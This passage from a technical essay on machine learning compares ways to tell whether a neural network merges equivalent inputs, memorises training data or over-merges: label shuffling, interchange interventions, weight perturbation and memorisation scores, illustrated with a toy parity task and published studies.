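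Even an assumption about small alterations can be unsafe, because exact equality carries over from one pair to the next. For example, a designer might reasonably decide that turning a digit by 10 degrees never changes what it is. If the network then gives every image exactly the same vector after such a turn, eighteen turns also leave the vector unchanged, so a 6 and a 9 get the same vector. If the match is only approximate and each turn moves the vector by 0.1, the differences may add up to as much as 1.8, which could be enough to distinguish the two digits. A similar chain of slight changes in tint can remove the colour of the campions from the representation.

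How easily the damage can be undone depends on where the method acts. If an exactly invariant layer gives 6 and 9 the same representation, that layer has to be replaced or bypassed. A model that ignores a nut allergy after output matching may still have quite different vectors for prompts with and without the allergy, as Gemma 3 4B did for prompts with and without a user's opinion. Further training could teach the model to use that difference. After activation matching, the words about the allergy still have their own vectors, because the loss covers only the words that both prompts share.

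## Tests that separate benign merging from memorisation

A network can reach a very low training loss even if it fails to distinguish inputs that need different answers or learns nothing that applies to new inputs. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that for almost any source of data with two well-separated classes, some network labels every training example correctly but generalises poorly. Merged training vectors don't rule out memorisation either, because image classifiers also merge training images that share a random label. A tester has to look at new inputs, later tasks and the effect of changing the network.

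### Three networks with the same training results

Suppose three networks are trained to predict whether the number of ones in an eight-bit string is divisible by four. The training strings all contain 0, 1, 4, 5 or 8 ones, so dividing the count by four leaves a remainder of 0 (answer "yes") or 1 (answer "no"). Strings with remainders of 2 and 3 also need "no", but none are in the training set. The tester also holds out half of the strings with remainders of 0 and 1.

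Each network turns the string into a vector and computes everything else from that vector.

- The rule learner has four points, one for each remainder, and sends every string to the right one.
- The memoriser has a "yes" point and a "no" point. It looks up each training string and sends any other string to one of the two points at random.
- The over-merger also has a "yes" point and a "no" point, but it sends every string, old or new, to the point for its correct answer.

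All the numbers in this table are invented. The new strings include equal numbers with each remainder.

| Invented measurement | Rule learner | Memoriser | Over-merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, training strings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance between training strings, same remainder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Distance between training strings, different remainders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
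| Correct answers, new strings | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Distance between new strings, same remainder | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| The same distance after training on shuffled labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Distance between new strings, remainders 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Later task: odd or even? | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| An answer changes after a swap between equivalent strings | 0% | 50% | 0% |
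| "Odd or even" changes after a swap between remainders 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

### 1. State the equivalence

The tester first writes down which inputs are equivalent. This depends on the network's task. If the network only has to answer this one question about complete strings, two strings are equivalent when they need the same answer. In that case, the over-merger has learned the task perfectly, and the rule learner keeps equivalent strings apart. If more symbols may follow, as the remaining steps assume, strings are equivalent only when their remainders match.

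Which inputs should count as equivalent depends on how people will use the network, so no measurement of the network can confirm that the tester has chosen the right equivalence. Writing down the equivalence before looking at any vectors at least keeps the tester from choosing one to fit the vectors that have merged.

### 2. Compare new pairs

Next, the tester measures the distances between pairs of new strings, some equivalent and some not. This identifies the memoriser. Its new strings with the same remainder are 0.51 apart on average, because half of the pairs end up on different points, and its strings with different remainders are no further apart.

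The tester can tell the over-merger from the rule learner only by comparing strings with remainder 1 to strings with remainder 2. The held-out half of the original collection contains no strings with remainder 2, so the tester has to draw pairs from the whole task.

If a network represents new equivalent inputs much closer together than non-equivalent ones, merging extends beyond the training set. A network that represents equivalent inputs far apart may still have learned the rule, because later layers may ignore the difference.

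### 3. Shuffle the labels

The tester then retrains each network on the same strings with their labels shuffled. All three can still fit the labels and merge training strings that share a label, but they represent new strings at random. The memoriser already did this before the labels were shuffled. The rule learner and the over-merger did not, so they must have merged new equivalent strings only because the original labels followed a rule.

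A shuffled run can also provide a better baseline than the odds of guessing. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) studies an associative memory, a network that stores pairs of patterns and recalls one member of a pair when given the other. The pairs were immune-cell receptors and the protein fragments they recognise. The memory named the right fragment for about 10 per cent of new receptors. That is about twenty times the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 220 fragments, but only about twice the 4.8 per cent the memory scored when the labels were shuffled. A likely reason the shuffled score is higher than guessing is that some fragments are much more common in the data than others, and shuffling preserves their frequencies.

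Shuffling doesn't reveal near-copies, however. Agliari and colleagues warn that some of their new receptors may differ from stored ones in only a few places, which would make generalisation look better than it is. Requiring a minimum distance between training and test inputs fixes this.

The tester can also scramble the inputs instead of the labels. In another experiment, Agliari and colleagues stored short requests to a digital assistant together with their intents, such as setting an alarm. An encoder gave similarly worded requests similar codes. They then replaced it with an encoder that ignores meaning and gives every request an unrelated random code:

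| Encoder | Stored requests recalled | New requests given the right intent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word and letter patterns | 70% | 58% |
| Plain word counts | 75% | 65% |
| Random code | 35% | 0.8% |

With 150 intents, guessing would be right 0.7 per cent of the time. The paper describes memorisation as preserved under the random code, but recall fell by half. Recall was still about fifty times better than guessing, while performance on new requests was no better than guessing. With every encoder, the memory has to link many stored requests to a single intent, but this mapping extended to new requests only when the codes reflected the requests' wording.

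Agliari and colleagues conclude that generalisation comes from the encoder, not the storage rule. The random-code control is weak evidence for this, because a random code for a new request contains no information about its intent, so no learner could do better than chance. The control is more useful for checking the test itself. If a network generalises despite random codes, information has leaked, perhaps because the same requests appear in both the training and test sets.

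For this check, each whole input needs its own random code. Nanda and colleagues' transformer received each number as an arbitrary symbol, but it could still learn to add because the same symbols recur in many pairs. It could not have done so if each pair had been given its own random code.

### 4. Try continuations and later tasks

If a network can read further symbols, Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction tests show whether it treats histories alike when it should. If it can't, it can help to set a later task, in which the tester freezes the vectors and fits a new output layer to predict whether the number of ones is odd or even, using labelled strings with every remainder.

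The rule learner's vectors give the right answer for every string. The over-merger's "yes" point contains only even strings, but its "no" point combines the odd remainders 1 and 3 with the even remainder 2. The best any output layer can do is call every string at the "yes" point even and every string at the "no" point odd, which is right for three of the four remainders.

Success shows only that the vectors contain the distinction this task needs. A network that merged remainders 1 and 3 would score 100 per cent at telling odd from even, then fail when it read another symbol. Failure can mean that the distinction is gone or that the new output layer couldn't use it. In Yang and colleagues' image classifier, for example, distinctions survived as very small differences within clusters that seemed to have collapsed.

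### 5. Swap the activations

The distance between two vectors does not show whether the network uses the difference between them. To find out, the tester can replace one input's vector with the other's. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such experiments, credits the method to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021.

Suppose the target string is 11000000 and the source string is 11111100. They contain two and six ones, and both counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

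1. Run the network on the source string and save its vector at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the target string as far as the same layer.
3. Replace the target's vector with the saved one.
4. Run the later layers and compare the answers with the target's original answers.

Swapping the vectors of equivalent strings should leave the answers unchanged. It does in the rule learner, and it still would if the vectors also held a copy of each string, provided no later layer read that copy. In the memoriser, half of these swaps change an answer.

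The over-merger also passes this test, because it gives equivalent strings the same vector. A network whose later layers ignored the vector would pass too, as could happen in a transformer, where later layers can also take information from other positions. The tester therefore repeats the swap with a source that should change the answer, such as 10000000. The network should then output "odd" for the target. The rule learner does, but the over-merger's answer stays the same.

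*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looks for algorithms inside a language model, scores such experiments by the proportion of swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. Because a prompt often has many reasonable continuations, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swaps vectors in both directions at each layer and measures how many of the ten most probable next tokens match those of the source.

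Swaps give direct evidence about what a trained network uses, but they can't show whether it had to merge equivalent inputs to learn the rule.

### When a swap gives the right answer for the wrong reason

Swapping the whole vector doesn't show which part of it matters, so researchers often swap only some of its coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the new vector as

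$$\hat h = A^{-1}\big((I-D)\,A h_{\text{target}} + D\,A h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Here $A$ expresses a vector in new coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ selects the coordinates that come from the source. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for instance, $D$ could select the ten directions that the output layer uses.

Combining coordinates from two of a network's vectors may give a vector that the network never produces by itself. For example, if its ordinary vectors fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce vectors outside the ordinary range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

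A vector outside the ordinary range does no harm if later layers are unaffected by what makes it unusual. But suppose a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1.5)$. Within the circle, $h_1+h_2$ is at most about 1.41, so the unit always outputs zero. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5 and may change the answer. The swap could then produce the answer the tester expected through a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

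Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave four language models extra pathways that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then made about 1.4 million interventions and checked which successful ones depended on the planted pathways. The distance from each altered vector to its nearest ordinary neighbour did not identify those interventions. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to ordinary vectors than genuine successes were.

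Liu and Chen instead rerun the network while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the decision disappears, it depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

It is less clear how often tests on real networks mislead in this way. Liu and Chen, who report that earlier researchers disagreed about this, found signs of the problem in at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found signs in about 30 per cent of successes on one grammar task, but only when they searched for a direction to swap after excluding those that normally carry the information. Swapping whole vectors between two real inputs seems safer because the network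 itself produces each vector, although the swapped-in vector may still clash with the activations at other positions.

### Change a weight and compare equivalent outputs

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, change a network's weights instead of its activations. Each of their networks takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's response to every input. Two of these networks draw the same, nearly symmetrical skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other started from random weights and learned to copy that skull by gradient descent.

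Mirror-image pixels in the image are roughly equivalent inputs, because they need almost the same colour. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight in the bred network, the two sides of the image usually changed together. Some weights controlled recognisable features, such as how far the mouth opened, and one made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry. Its hidden units also showed no symmetry before the output layer, whereas symmetry appeared early in the bred network. Kumar and colleagues call a representation "fractured" when a network computes the same thing separately in different contexts.

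Two ways of computing the distance of a number from zero show why the test works:

$$f(x) = w\,|x|, \qquad g(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

With every weight equal to 1, both functions give 2 for $x=2$ and for $x=-2$. Raising $w$ to 1.1 changes both of $f$'s outputs to 2.2. Raising $w_1$ to 1.1 changes $g(2)$ to 2.2 but leaves $g(-2)$ at 2. For two equivalent inputs $u$ and $v$, one could score the mismatch as

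$$\frac{|\Delta(u)-\Delta(v)|}{|\Delta(u)|+|\Delta(v)|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in output. The score is 0 for $f$ and 1 for $g$.

A low score can't be interpreted on its own, because changing a constant in the output layer shifts every output equally, even in a lookup table. Outputs for nearby inputs also tend to change together in any smooth network. The tester would have to average over many weights and compare the equivalent pairs with non-equivalent pairs that are about as far apart.

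The skull is a poor basis for general conclusions. The network was trained on every pixel and reproduced them all, so the experiment doesn't link fracture to errors on new inputs. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the fracture either, since Kumar and colleagues note that the breeding algorithm also built needlessly large networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target picture. They suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent symmetry only once, but they did not test this.

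Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three trials, but gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in three others. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The error is consistent with separate procedures for office supplies and animals, but neither wrong answers nor, by Kumar and colleagues' own argument, correct ones can show how a model represents addition.

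### Remove a training example

One way to test whether a network has memorised an example is to remove that example from the training set and retrain. Feldman's memorisation score is the resulting drop in the probability that the network gets the example right. If one of the memoriser's training strings is removed, it has only a 50% chance of getting that string right, so the score is 0.5. The rule learner and the over-merger both score 0, so this test can't detect over-merging. Yu and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean fitting every training label, which all three networks do.

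Because training is partly random, a reliable score requires many runs. Testing every example separately would be slow, so the tester can train many networks on random halves of the data and, for each example, compare the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault because, as Feldman argues, accuracy can depend on memorising rare examples. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 bird photographs. Each of 100 uncommon species accounts for one photograph in a thousand, and each of 100,000 oddities accounts for one in a million. On average, about 37 of the uncommon species and 100 of the oddities appear exactly once in the collection.

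The learner therefore has about 137 birds that it has seen only once, and it can't tell the uncommon species from the oddities. Suppose also that nothing else reveals their labels, but one photograph is enough to recognise the same kind of bird again. Memorising every label lets the learner identify the 37 uncommon species, which make up 3.7 per cent of new photographs. The oddities add only 0.01 per cent, but the learner can't leave them out without risking the useful labels.

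Removing an example from the training set and measuring accuracy on related inputs helps show whether memorising that example was useful. Removing the only photograph of an uncommon species lowers accuracy on new photographs of that species as well as on the removed one, whereas removing one of the memoriser's strings affects only that string.

### Recited and recollected text

Removing one copy of an example shows little if the training data contains others. A language model that memorises a passage from a hundred copies would probably also memorise it from ninety-nine, so Feldman's score would be close to zero. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates memorised passages by how often they occur in the training data. It calls them "recollected" if they occur up to five times and "recited"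 if they occur more often.

Eichin and colleagues test recall by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the next 32 exactly when it always chooses the most probable token. A model could also pass by continuing an obvious pattern, so they exclude code and passages with repeated sections. They compare the remaining passages with others from the same two frequency groups that the model does not reproduce. Exact reproduction is a fragile criterion. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed when Eichin and colleagues repeated the test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

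Eichin and colleagues also looked for the weights whose changes during training on each passage had most reduced the model's error on that passage. Setting a very small share of Pythia-1B's roughly one billion weights to zero removed nearly all exact recall. The smaller interventions that achieved this changed the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. This suggests that recall depended on information largely specific to the memorised passages, because removing a widely used rule should have done more damage elsewhere. They caution that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

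The order in which abilities appear is a less reliable test. Nanda and colleagues' transformer memorised its training pairs long before it could add new ones. But in Pythia-1B, word-for-word recall and basic grammar developed over the same early part of training, so a model's ability to recite passages doesn't show that it hasn't learned any rules.
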